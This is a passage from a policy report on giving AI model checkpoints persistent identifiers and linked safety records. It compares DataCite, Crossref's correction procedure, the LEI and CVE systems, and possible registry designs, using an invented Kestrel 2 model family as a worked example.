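ISO 26324 requires registrants to record metadata "promptly and accurately", according to the DOI Foundation's *Requirements on Metadata Registration*. The foundation's *DOI Kernel elements* lists only three descriptive elements that every record must include: the DOI name, the object's primary type (such as a creation or an event) and its structural type (for a creation, this can be physical, digital, a performance or an abstraction). The object's title, its maker and any linked works are optional. The foundation's *Basic Information Contained in the DOI Kernel* adds administrative details, such as which agency issued the DOI and when. A minimal record for checkpoint B of the invented Kestrel 2 family could therefore consist of `10.99999/z9k1`, "creation", "digital" and these administrative details.

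Registration agencies ask for more. Version 4.7 of DataCite's metadata schema (2026) has six mandatory fields: identifier, creator, title, publisher, publication year and resource type. Registrants must also supply a web address, which DataCite does not count as part of the schema. A registrant who lacks a mandatory value can enter a standard code such as ":unkn", for unknown, so a formally complete record can contain very little information.

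DataCite's "Model" resource type is an awkward fit for AI models. DataCite defines it as a model that represents "empirical objects, phenomena, or physical processes", and gives a 3D model as its example. A language model's weights do not obviously represent anything of this kind. Registrants can add a description in their own words, so a registry could use "Model" with the description "AI model checkpoint". It would have to use the same wording every time, or a search for checkpoints would miss some.

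DataCite's relation types are more useful. Each one describes how the registered object relates to another object:

| Relation type | Possible use in the Kestrel 2 family |
|---|---|
| IsVersionOf | Links checkpoint B to the family's concept identifier |
| IsNewVersionOf | Links checkpoint B to checkpoint A |
| IsDerivedFrom | Links the compressed copy of B to checkpoint B |
| IsDocumentedBy | Links checkpoint B to its system card |
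| IsReviewedBy | Links the system card to an outside evaluator's report |
| HasMetadata | Links checkpoint B to a fuller record in another format |
| Other | Links two objects in a way that the registrant explains |

Braga and colleagues propose linking a retrained model to its predecessor with a field called "IsDerivationOf". DataCite has no relation type with that name, but its IsDerivedFrom type records the same relationship.

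Version 4.7 of DataCite's metadata schema added "Other" and let registrants link to SWHIDs, which anyone can compute from a file's contents. DataCite describes SWHIDs as identifiers for source code, so they suit the software that runs a model better than its weights. The hash of the weights could go in the alternate identifier field, which accepts any type of identifier for the same file.

DataCite's metadata schema has no fields for safety tests, risks or safeguards. DataCite designed the schema for citing and finding research of every kind, and it expects each community to keep its own detailed metadata. A model registry could follow this division by putting the basic facts in the DOI record and linking that record to a separate safety record.

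### Three proposals for additional fields

Braga and colleagues propose eight mandatory fields beyond the usual bibliographic ones. The three technical fields are the type of algorithm, a hash that links to the code repository, and a public key. The three governance fields are the training data, a link to the model card, and a statement of regulatory compliance, which they call an ethical alignment report. The last two are a summary for non-experts and the name of the legally responsible institution. The proposal has no separate field for test results or known risks, so it depends heavily on the model card for that information.

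McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national registries that governments would run. Developers would register each frontier model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. Their list has eleven items:

- the developer
- whether the model is open source
- its size in parameters
- the computation used in training
- the training data
- the architecture
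- the hardware
- the security that protects the model
- the methods and results of the developer's tests
- the model's functions
- monitoring after deployment

McKernon and colleagues would save developers work by letting them group models into families and maintain information only for the most capable model on each measure. This could leave out the model that an investigator needs. For example, the compressed copy of checkpoint B, which gave the dangerous answer about cleaning products, would probably not be Kestrel's most capable model on any measure.

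The most detailed proposal is SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP*, a European format for catalogues of machine-learning models. SEMIC, an EU programme that helps public bodies exchange data, published the current version in May 2026. The format has about 50 fields for each model, many labelled with the part of the EU's AI Act or AI Code of Practice they come from. Only six are mandatory: creation date, file, identifier, name, training data and version.

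Two of those six would cause trouble for closed models. Every file needs an address from which people can download it, which a closed model does not have. A developer could enter the address of an information page, but that would defeat the purpose of the field. The training data field must list at least one dataset with a title, a description and a collection date. The developer of a closed model could meet this requirement with a single vague entry.

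The *MLDCAT-AP* fields most relevant to safety are optional. A developer can list each risk with its probability, severity and mitigation, describe adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and give a checksum for each file, but a catalogue entry without any of these would still be valid. *MLDCAT-AP* lets developers record risks in more detail than *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024), a draft for researchers that puts all of a model's risks and biases in one free-text field.

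| Information | Braga and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | SEMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible organisation | Required | Required | Optional |
| Training data | Required | Required | Required |
| Link to a system card | Required | Not listed | No dedicated field |
| Hash | Required, for the code repository | Not listed | Optional, for the model's files |
| Test results | Only in the model card | Required | Optional |
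| Risks and mitigations | Only in the model card | Not listed | Optional |
| Monitoring after release | Not listed | Required | Not listed |
| Which checkpoint the testers ran | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Corrected or withdrawn claims | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The last two rows show the most serious gaps. All three proposals attach documents or results to a model without allowing for tests run on weights other than the released ones, or for results that later turn out to be wrong.

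### How developers publish system cards

Developers usually publish system cards as PDF files on their own servers. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) links to such PDFs for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also treats Microsoft's Transparency Notes for its Copilot products as equivalent to system cards, so a registry that searched only for documents called "system card" would miss some equivalent documents.

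A PDF can be hard to find and can easily become separated from later corrections. In *System Card*, Willison (2025) linked directly to the 120-page file for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic did not seem to have a landing page for it. Anthropic has since listed its cards by model on its documentation site.

Some cards cover more than one model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card*, for example, has an addendum for Claude 3.5. Sometimes a reader needs two cards to understand one model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company's safety policy did not require new evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, because the model was not notably more capable than Claude Opus 4 (a threshold equivalent to four times the effective computation) and had not accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily. A registry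 record for Opus 4.1 should therefore also link to the Opus 4 card and show which tests Anthropic ran on which model.

A few system cards already have DOIs. The preprint server arXiv registers a DOI with DataCite for every paper, and OpenAI posted its cards for GPT-4o and o1 there in 2024. These DOIs identify the documents, not the models. Each one leads to the latest version of its document, so, like a concept identifier, it does not show which version an author cited.

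Cards can also be late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A registry could show an empty field and the number of days since release, though it could not force either company to write a card sooner.

Developers sometimes revise cards after publication. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, and its changelog starts the next day. Anthropic corrected two typos in model names and removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. The changelog records the removal but does not reproduce the quotation, so readers need a copy of the first version to see what it said.

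Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by comparing copies of a document, but they have to interpret the results. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry from an automated tracker, counted 251 modified sentences on 14 July. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks. Anthropic had also added a changelog describing an update of 10 July. Readers can use the changelog to see which changes the developer thinks matter, but it might omit some that the tracker catches. A registry that archived every version would let readers check the changelog against the tracker's results.

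The opposite failure, a card that stays the same while the model changes, may be more common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) argues that developers rarely revise their documentation after major capability updates, training adjustments and safety interventions.

The quality of the documents also varies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model may generate harmful content but do not describe the tests, the failures testers saw or the attacks that weaken the model's safeguards. Many cards also do not disclose that a model was trained on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from. The paper found no meaningful association between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, and the use of safety terms depended more on the developer.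 User demand therefore does not seem to produce better cards, which is a reason for a registry to make specific fields mandatory.

### The o3 that ARC Prize tested

In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test its unreleased reasoning model, o3. The model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Readers could easily have assumed that these scores described the version of o3 that was later released.

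OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the earlier one o3-preview and lists five differences:

- The released o3 was a different model from the one in the December test.
- It could process images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It could not use as much computation when answering.
- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI-1, while o3-preview's training had included 75% of that dataset.
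- OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products.

The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned no answer to seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still well below o3-preview's lower result. At the high setting, it answered only 37 tasks, too few for a reliable score. The gap does not show how much the weights alone mattered, because the two models also used different amounts of computation.

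ARC Prize handled the mismatch well. It kept the December scores online and added a dated note to the top of *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* to explain that the released model was not the one it had tested. But anyone who had saved or quoted the original post would not have seen the note.

In a registry, o3-preview and o3 would have separate identifiers, and the December scores would belong to o3-preview. Separate identifiers would matter more for safety tests, because fine-tuning for chat could change how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Each safety result therefore needs a field for the tested checkpoint's identifier. If a developer relies on tests of an earlier checkpoint, DataCite's new "Other" relation could link the released model to that checkpoint, with the explanation "safety tests performed on".

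### Correcting a safety claim

Journals have had to solve a similar problem, because other authors may cite an article for years before someone finds a mistake in it. Under Crossref's *Registering updates*, the publisher normally leaves the article unchanged and publishes a separate correction or retraction notice with its own DOI. The notice's record includes the article's DOI, and Crossref then marks the article as updated. One notice can correct several articles.

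Crossref discourages publishers from changing an article without issuing a notice, because a reader who downloaded the earlier version could not tell what had changed, and nobody could cite the two versions separately. Crossref's *Crossmark registering updates* exempts spelling and formatting changes from this rule, so correcting Anthropic's typos in the Mythos Preview card would not have needed a notice. Correcting the quotation from the wrong model would have needed one, because the quotation could affect how readers interpret the card.

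Suppose that checkpoint B's system card reported that B had refused all 400 requests for dangerous mixtures of household chemicals. In September 2027 the developer discovers a fault in its scoring software, which had counted any answer that began with a warning as a refusal, even if instructions followed. After rescoring, B had refused only 372 requests, or 93%. The developer could correct the claim in four steps:

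1. It keeps the original card, `10.99999/b5d2`, online and unaltered.
2. It publishes a notice, `10.99999/n7f4`, that gives the old figure, the new figure and the cause of the error.
3. It publishes a corrected card, `10.99999/e1w6`.
4. The registry marks the original card as corrected, along with the record of every model that relies on it.

The fourth step goes beyond Crossref's procedure, which marks only the documents that the notice names. The compressed copy of B has no card, so its record points to B's card. Without the fourth step, someone who looked up the compressed copy would see no sign of the correction. The correction changes the investigator's likely explanation of the cleaning-product incident. B itself had given dangerous instructions in 28 of the tests, so compression may not have caused the fault.

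This procedure depends on developers reporting their own mistakes. Crossref's *Encouraging even greater reporting of corrections and retractions* acknowledged that publishers had left many corrections and retractions unregistered. To encourage registration, Crossref abolished the extra fee for this service from January 2020. A model registry should let developers register corrections at no charge from the start.

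Developers also have more to lose than journals if they withdraw a safety claim. An outside evaluator who disagreed with a card could publish a report with its own DOI and link it to the card with DataCite's "Reviews" relation. The evaluator would not need the developer's permission, since the link would be in the evaluator's record. The registry could then show the report on the card's page, whether or not the developer accepted its findings.

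### Public and restricted fields

Some safety information, such as the prompts that made checkpoint B give dangerous instructions, could help an attacker if the registry published it. But the registry would be of little use to the public if developers could withhold whatever they considered sensitive.

McKernon and colleagues propose a "pragmatically confidential" registry under direct government control. The labels in *MLDCAT-AP* could allow confidentiality to be set field by field. They show which fields come from Annex XI of the AI Act, which covers information that developers must be able to give regulators, and which come from Annex XII, which covers information for companies that build products on a model. The licence and intended use are in both annexes, but the description of adversarial testing is only in Annex XI.

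These labels would make a poor rule for public access, because they would hide the test descriptions that many developers already publish in their system cards. A better rule would be to divide the information on each subject, publishing the result and restricting only the details that could cause harm or reveal trade secrets:

| Subject | Public | Regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Method, number of prompts, results | Successful prompts and the answers |
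| Weights | Hash, and whether the developer still has them | Storage locations and security measures |
| Training | Types and main sources of data | Full list of datasets and records of computation |
| Incidents | Date, affected identifiers, outcome | Users' conversations |

The restricted material could not go in the DOI record. Crossref, for example, shares all its members' metadata through free public interfaces. The registry would need a second database for this material, which could use the same identifiers. For each restricted document, the public record should give the title, the date and the authorities that can read it, so that nobody mistakes a withheld finding for the absence of one. The public record could also include a cryptographic commitment to the document, like those Anthropic published for undisclosed vulnerabilities.

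### A complete record for checkpoint B

The following record shows how these parts could fit together. The developer, "Example AI", and the model are fictional. The record is dated 20 October 2027, six months after the release of checkpoint B, when the developer would be due to check it under McKernon and colleagues' schedule.

| Field | Entry | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `10.99999/z9k1` | DataCite, mandatory |
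| Creator | Example AI | DataCite, mandatory |
| Title | Kestrel 2, checkpoint B | DataCite, mandatory |
| Publisher | Example AI | DataCite, mandatory |
| Publication year | 2027 | DataCite, mandatory |
| Resource type | Model: AI model checkpoint | DataCite, mandatory |
| Version | B | DataCite, optional |
| Created | 9 April 2027 | DataCite, optional |
| Available | 20 April to 8 July 2027 | DataCite, optional |
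| SHA-256 hash of the weights | `3f9a1c7e5b08d264e1f7930a6cd2485b90be17f3a4562dc87e0b39f1d85c642a` | DataCite, optional |
| Is version of | `10.99999/q4x8` (Kestrel 2) | DataCite, optional |
| Is derived from | `10.99999/m2t7` (checkpoint A) | DataCite, optional |
| Is source of | `10.99999/h8p5` (compressed copy), `10.99999/c6w3` (checkpoint C) | DataCite, optional |
| Is documented by | `10.99999/e1w6` (current card), `10.99999/b5d2` (original card) | DataCite, optional |
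| Status | Retired; the developer still has the weights | Registry |
| Services | API, 20 April to 8 July 2027, safety filter version 1 | Registry |
| Checkpoint tested | `10.99999/z9k1`, without a safety filter, 12 to 16 April 2027 | Registry |
| Main safety result | Refused 372 of 400 requests for dangerous household mixtures | Registry |
| Corrections | `10.99999/n7f4`, 14 September 2027: refusals reduced from 400 to 372 | Registry |
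| Incidents | None reported for this checkpoint; one for `10.99999/h8p5`, 6 June 2027 | Registry |
| Restricted documents | Successful prompts and answers, 16 April 2027, regulators only | Registry |
| Last checked by the developer | 20 October 2027 | Registry |

All six identifiers date from 2027, so the publication year alone would not distinguish B from the rest of the family. The record therefore needs the version and exact dates, which DataCite makes optional. In DataCite's recommended format, a citation would read: Example AI (2027): Kestrel 2, checkpoint B. Version B. Example AI. (Model). doi:10.99999/z9k1.

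The compressed copy's record would have its own hash and dates, but its "checkpoint tested" field would still contain `10.99999/z9k1`, so readers could see immediately that the tests had not covered the compressed weights.

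## Who could issue identifiers when developers are few

Some organisation has to accept checkpoint B's record, return it if a mandatory field is empty, and keep it online after Example AI loses interest in Kestrel 2. In the DOI system, registration agencies do this for thousands of registrants. An agency for frontier models might have a dozen, which affects its costs and its ability to refuse customers' requests.

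### How many models and developers there are

The research institute Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models in mid-2025 that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Twelve developers had made them:

| Developer | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu | 2 each |
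| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA | 1 each |

Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. At California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it estimates that only two models qualify: xAI's Grok 3 and, with less confidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

These estimates are rough because many developers do not disclose how much computation they use. Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known figures. If Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the model would be above California's threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have crossed it. The two sources agree about xAI but not about the second company. An agency therefore could not compile a complete list of its members from public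 information. Developers would have to identify themselves, or an authority with the power to ask them would have to supply the list.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected rapid growth in the number of frontier AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated how much computation the industry would use for training and how it would divide that between large and small models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method with three scenarios for investment and competition.

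| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch's come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios.

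Later data neither confirm nor refute the forecasts. Epoch's central scenario assumed that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, and found that releases had fallen in every major region. But the count comes from Epoch's database, and researchers add older models to it as they find them, so the fall may shrink or disappear. Information about the largest models is also scarce. An Epoch AI summary online in September 2026 still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also reports that training computation for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the true record is probably several times higher.

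Most of the forecast growth comes from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs get larger. A registry could instead define frontier models relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, although their 90% interval spans 6 to 35.

Neither forecast counts checkpoints. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a registry that followed the weights rule would give them separate identifiers. If there were 15 new models a year and each was a family like Kestrel 2, with five sets of weights and one concept identifier, the registry would issue 90 identifiers a year, or fewer than two a week.

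### Originals and derivatives

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, compared with the 33 that Epoch found. Most are too small or specialised to need a frontier registry. But some are compressed or fine-tuned copies of powerful open-weight models, which an investigator may need to trace to the original.

Hugging Face and DataCite already register DOIs for these derivatives on request, but few owners ask for one, and adding agencies would not by itself change that. This weakens the case for a federation of agencies, which at first seems to suit derivatives much better than originals. People all over the world make derivatives for purposes that no central office could follow, and a federation can add an agency whenever a new group of users needs one.

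One small office could handle the volume for the originals. The case for several agencies is political. Of the twelve developers in Epoch's count, seven are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. A Chinese developer, which already has to file its public services with its own government, might refuse to send safety documents to an agency in the United States, and an American developer might refuse to send them to one in China. The DOI system could accommodate both, as it already has two Chinese agencies. All DOIs resolve through the same directory, so a reader would not need to know which agency had registered a model.

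Even with a shared directory, the two agencies could require different safety fields. For example, only one might require the identifier of the tested checkpoint. They would need a common set of rules, which the DOI Foundation does not write for individual industries.

### What a small agency would cost

An illustrative calculation shows how far the DOI Foundation's warning about small agencies applies to frontier models. If the foundation had to recover €1.2 million a year from thirteen agencies, the present twelve and a new one for AI models, each would pay about €92,300 under the equal-fee formula in its 2016 handbook. If the new agency registered 200 checkpoints a year, it would pay about €460 for each one.

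The agency also needs staff. If it employed five people at a total cost of €500,000, it would have to raise about €592,300 a year:

| Identifiers per year | Foundation's fee, per identifier | Fee and staff, per identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | €2,308 | €14,808 |
| 200 | €462 | €2,962 |
| 1,000 | €92 | €592 |

If each identifier cost almost €15,000, a developer might well decide that a compressed copy did not need one. The agency could avoid this by charging for membership and making each registration free. Twelve developers would then pay about €49,400 each, however many checkpoints they released.

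The membership fee would be trivial for the largest developers. *SB 53 FAQs* reports expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, so the fee would be less than 0.1 per cent of that cost. A small company that publishes open weights might find it harder to pay. The agency could set its fees by revenue, as BSI does for manufacturers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's law also separates large developers from small ones by revenue.

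The handbook's warning therefore applies mainly to agencies that depend on registration fees. The DOI Foundation also lets an agency fund registration from its other services or from outside sources, and an agency can be commercial, governmental or non-profit. A public grant of €600,000 a year would cover the whole illustrative budget, so funding is a much smaller obstacle than the question of who would control the agency.

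### An agency that depends on the companies it registers

An agency with twelve members would risk more by offending one of them than Crossref does with 25,000. The risk would be greater if a few members paid most of the fees. If fees were proportional to the number of models in Epoch's count, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would together pay 58% of the total, and the agency would lose 24% of its fee income if OpenAI left.

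The agency might then hesitate over the decisions that make a safety registry useful. It has to reject a record that does not name the tested checkpoint, mark a system card as corrected even on the day the developer announces a new product, and display an outside evaluator's critical report beside the developer's own. A developer that disliked these decisions could ask for something milder than a false record, such as more time or a less prominent link.

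The governance described in the DOI Foundation's *The Foundation* would make this worse, because an agency controlled by AI developers would join the board and help set the rules that bind its own members. But the agency would have only one of the thirteen directors, and the foundation's rules mostly concern resolution, basic metadata and fees.

The developers would have far more power inside the agency. An agency chooses its additional fields, and this one would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new identifier and which documents can stay confidential. If the developers held all the seats on its board, they could make the safety fields optional without asking the DOI Foundation. Publishers control Crossref in much the same way, but they want correct links to one another's articles and gain little from a weak record. AI developers also benefit from accurate names, because mix-ups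 between models cause them trouble, but they have less reason to want a permanent public list of the safety claims they have corrected.

Some safeguards would help even if developers paid all the costs. Evaluators, regulators and users of the registry could hold a majority of the seats. The agency could publish every exemption it granted and the reason for it. It could also build a reserve. Two years of the illustrative budget, about €1.2 million, would be enough to keep the agency operating after it lost a large member, while it found other income.

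### Would competing agencies lower standards?

Competition could weaken an agency even if its board were independent. Suppose agency A requires developers to state how many prompts they used in each dangerous-capability test, and agency B accepts a link to any document called a system card. Both issue DOIs that resolve equally well. A developer with a thin system card will choose B, and A will have to relax its requirement or lose members.

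The DOI system offers little protection against this, because a developer could leave a strict agency for another even if the first had an exclusive field. The developer could also register the same checkpoint with two agencies, perhaps by accident, which would split the citations and incident reports between two DOIs. The agencies could detect the duplicate before issuing the second DOI if they all required a SHA-256 hash of the weights in an agreed file format.

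The harm from competition between agencies depends on the work they do. Under a weights rule, an agency only has to check that the hash is new and the mandatory fields are filled in, so agencies could safely compete on price and service. Deciding whether a system card describes its tests adequately, or whether a developer may withhold a result, takes a lot of judgement, so a developer could shop around for a lenient answer. One body should make these decisions for all the agencies, or at least hear appeals against them. The identifier system for companies in financial markets already separates rule-making from issuing.

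### The Legal Entity Identifier system

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and banks struggled to work out which firms dealt with which parts of the group, partly because databases identified companies differently. In 2011 the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to help create a common identifier. The result was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company, fund or other legal entity.

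The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system has three levels. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of more than 65 public authorities, oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in the public interest. GLEIF, a non-profit that the Financial Stability Board founded in Switzerland in 2014, accredits the issuers, checks each year that they still meet its requirements, and publishes all the records in one free database. Around forty issuers compete for customers, and a company can switch issuers and keep the same LEI.

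The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system resembles the DOI system, but DOI agencies control their foundation, whereas LEI issuers answer to a foundation that public authorities oversee. This difference matters a great deal for AI models because issuers that don't control the foundation cannot vote for weaker rules to attract customers.

LEI issuers also check more than DOI agencies do. They compare a company's name, address and legal form with an official source, such as a national business register, and the record shows whether they could confirm the details. The company must name the parent companies that include it in their accounts, or choose a standard reason for not doing so, such as that the information is not public. A model registry could copy this rule for derived models by requiring developers to name the parent checkpoint or give a reason for withholding it. Readers could then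 tell a model with a withheld parent from an original model.

An LEI issuer can confirm a company's address in a business register within minutes, but no such register exists for model weights. Confirming which checkpoint the testers had used would require an inspector with access to the developer's computers. An agency for AI models could therefore copy the LEI system's governance much more easily than its checks.

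Renewal is the LEI system's weak point. Each year, the company pays a fee to renew its LEI and the issuer checks the record again. If the company does not renew, the issuer marks the LEI as lapsed. The code still identifies the same company, but nobody has confirmed the details recently. In the early 2020s, companies renewed about two thirds of the LEIs that fell due, and about a third of all LEIs had lapsed. Many companies had needed the code for one transaction and had little reason to keep paying for it, since some rules accept a lapsed LEI.

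A developer would have even less reason to pay for the record of a model that it no longer sells. If a third of the records for the 200 checkpoints in the illustrative calculation lapsed, readers could not rely on those 67 to show whether the weights still existed or whether the developer had corrected the system card. The registry should therefore collect the cost of long-term upkeep when a developer registers a checkpoint, so that no record depends on a yearly payment. It could still ask developers to confirm their records every six months, as McKernon and colleagues propose, and show the date of the last confirmation.

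### The CVE programme

Software companies have gone further than the DOI system in letting interested parties issue identifiers. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives security flaws public numbers, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the programme with government money since 1999. More than 450 organisations can assign the numbers, including many software vendors, which number the flaws in their own products.

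A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor. The vendor decides whether it is a security flaw, assigns a CVE number and publishes a record, usually when a fix is ready. This saves time because the vendor knows the product best and has to write the fix anyway. But the vendor may prefer to keep the flaw off a public list. If it refuses to assign a number, the researcher can appeal to an organisation higher up in the CVE programme. All the records go into one public list in a common format, so outsiders can compare vendors. Epoch AI, for example, publishes trends in the number and severity of CVEs by reporting organisation.

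Vendors apply the CVE rules differently. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a numbering authority in 2024 and began to assign CVEs to almost any corrected bug that might affect security. A vendor that took a narrower view of which bugs qualify would have far fewer CVEs for software of the same quality. An AI developer that registered every compressed copy of its models could likewise appear to change them more often than a competitor that ignored the rules.

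Cloud services are the closest parallel to closed AI models. For years, vendors often gave no CVE identifier to a flaw in an online service if they could fix it themselves and customers had nothing to install. In 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for critical flaws of this kind so that customers would know about them. OpenAI's repair of image handling in GPT-6 Sol and Luna was a similar server-side fix, and customers learned of it because OpenAI chose to tell them.

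The right of appeal keeps vendors reasonably honest in the CVE programme because an outsider usually found the flaw and can prove that it exists. If Kestrel's developer retrained checkpoint B and kept the old identifier, customers might notice different answers, but they could not easily prove that the weights had changed. Letting developers issue their own identifiers would therefore be riskier for closed AI models than for software flaws. It would work better for open-weight models, because anyone could download the files and compare the hashes.

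On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its government contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for the programme, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Members of the board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the programme and end its dependence on a single government. In May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database.

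The CVE programme outlasted its funding extension and is still running. But its near-collapse showed that having hundreds of independent numbering authorities does not make a system resilient if one government pays for the part they share. The DOI system is less exposed to this risk because its agencies share the central costs. New databases can protect the records, but if each one issues its own numbers, users will again have several names for one flaw.

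### Four possible registries

| Design | Who would pay | Who would make the rules | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing DOI agency | All the agency's members | The agency's members, few of them AI developers | Hugging Face's DOIs, from DataCite |
| A new industry agency | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Vendors in the CVE programme |
| An independent agency with public oversight | Developers, governments or both | A separate board that public authorities oversee | The LEI system |
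| A single public registry | Taxpayers | A government or an EU institution | The EU's planned list of models with systemic risk |

An existing DOI agency such as DataCite could start soonest. DataCite already has most of the metadata fields a basic record would need. AI developers would be a small minority of its members, so they could not easily control it or threaten its income. But DataCite serves research organisations, and its members might not want to referee disputes about safety documents. It also has no special authority over AI developers, so a registry it ran alone would probably be a reliable catalogue of whatever they chose to submit.

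A new industry agency would have the most technical knowledge and probably the fullest cooperation from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be an obvious host. However, the agency would first have to persuade the DOI Foundation's board that it offered more than registration. Links from identifiers to safety documents and corrections might qualify. The more serious difficulty is control, because the agency would depend on a few companies, as described above, and would lack outside researchers like those who can challenge a vendor's decision in the CVE programme.

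An independent agency with public oversight would best prevent a few developers from controlling the issuer. Developers could still fund the agency, but they would not appoint most of its board, and a committee of public authorities could reject rules that served only the industry. The committee could include authorities from several countries, and several accredited issuers could work under one rulebook. A Chinese issuer and an American one could then both operate without competing to demand less of developers. This design would be the slowest to create because governments would have to agree on the agency's powers.

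A single public registry would have the most authority, and the EU has already built parts of one. The European Commission says the safety chapter of its code of practice concerns only a "small number of providers", so the volume of registrations would be manageable. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. If the developer does not do so, the Commission can designate the model itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The AI Office could therefore compile its list of registrants from these notifications and designations instead of inferring it from test scores.

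Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces the clause that requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August, with support from a panel of 60 independent experts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

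The EU's list would still be a poor substitute for a registry of checkpoints. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, Kestrel 2 would have one entry instead of six. The list would also omit models that developers offer only outside the EU. And because the AI Office enforces the law, developers might disclose as little as possible in a public record that the office could use against them.

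The EU could give its entries real DOIs without creating a new agency, because its Publications Office is already a DOI registration agency. It would have to extend that office's work beyond official EU documents. Other countries might hesitate to rely on an EU institution to issue identifiers for their own models, and a change of political priorities could threaten the registry's budget, as it did with CVE.

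The best arrangement would combine parts of these designs. DataCite or another existing agency could issue the DOIs, which would avoid the cost of a new agency. An independent board under public oversight could decide what a record must contain and settle disputes. Regulators could tell the board which developers have models above the threshold, where the law allows. If a government later withdrew its support, the identifiers would still resolve. The board would have to write its rules into a contract with the issuing agency, and the contract would have to require the agency to hand over the safety fields if another agency replaced it.

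The overseers would be the hardest part to arrange. The LEI system had the G20's backing and the urgency of a recent financial crisis, yet almost three years passed between the G20's request and the creation of GLEIF.

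## What would oblige or persuade developers to register

An agency with good rules would still need developers to submit records. Publishers register millions of DOIs a year, mostly without being legally required to, because the links bring them readers. A frontier developer would gain less from a registry, and critics could use a public record of its safety claims to attack it.

### Why publishers register

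Academic publishers founded Crossref in 2000 so that the references in one publisher's articles could link to another's website. Without a shared system, each pair of publishers would have needed its own agreement. One hundred publishers would have needed 4,950 agreements (100 × 99 ÷ 2), but only 100 with a common agency. A publisher that registers its articles gets readers from other members' reference lists, and the benefit grows as more publishers join.

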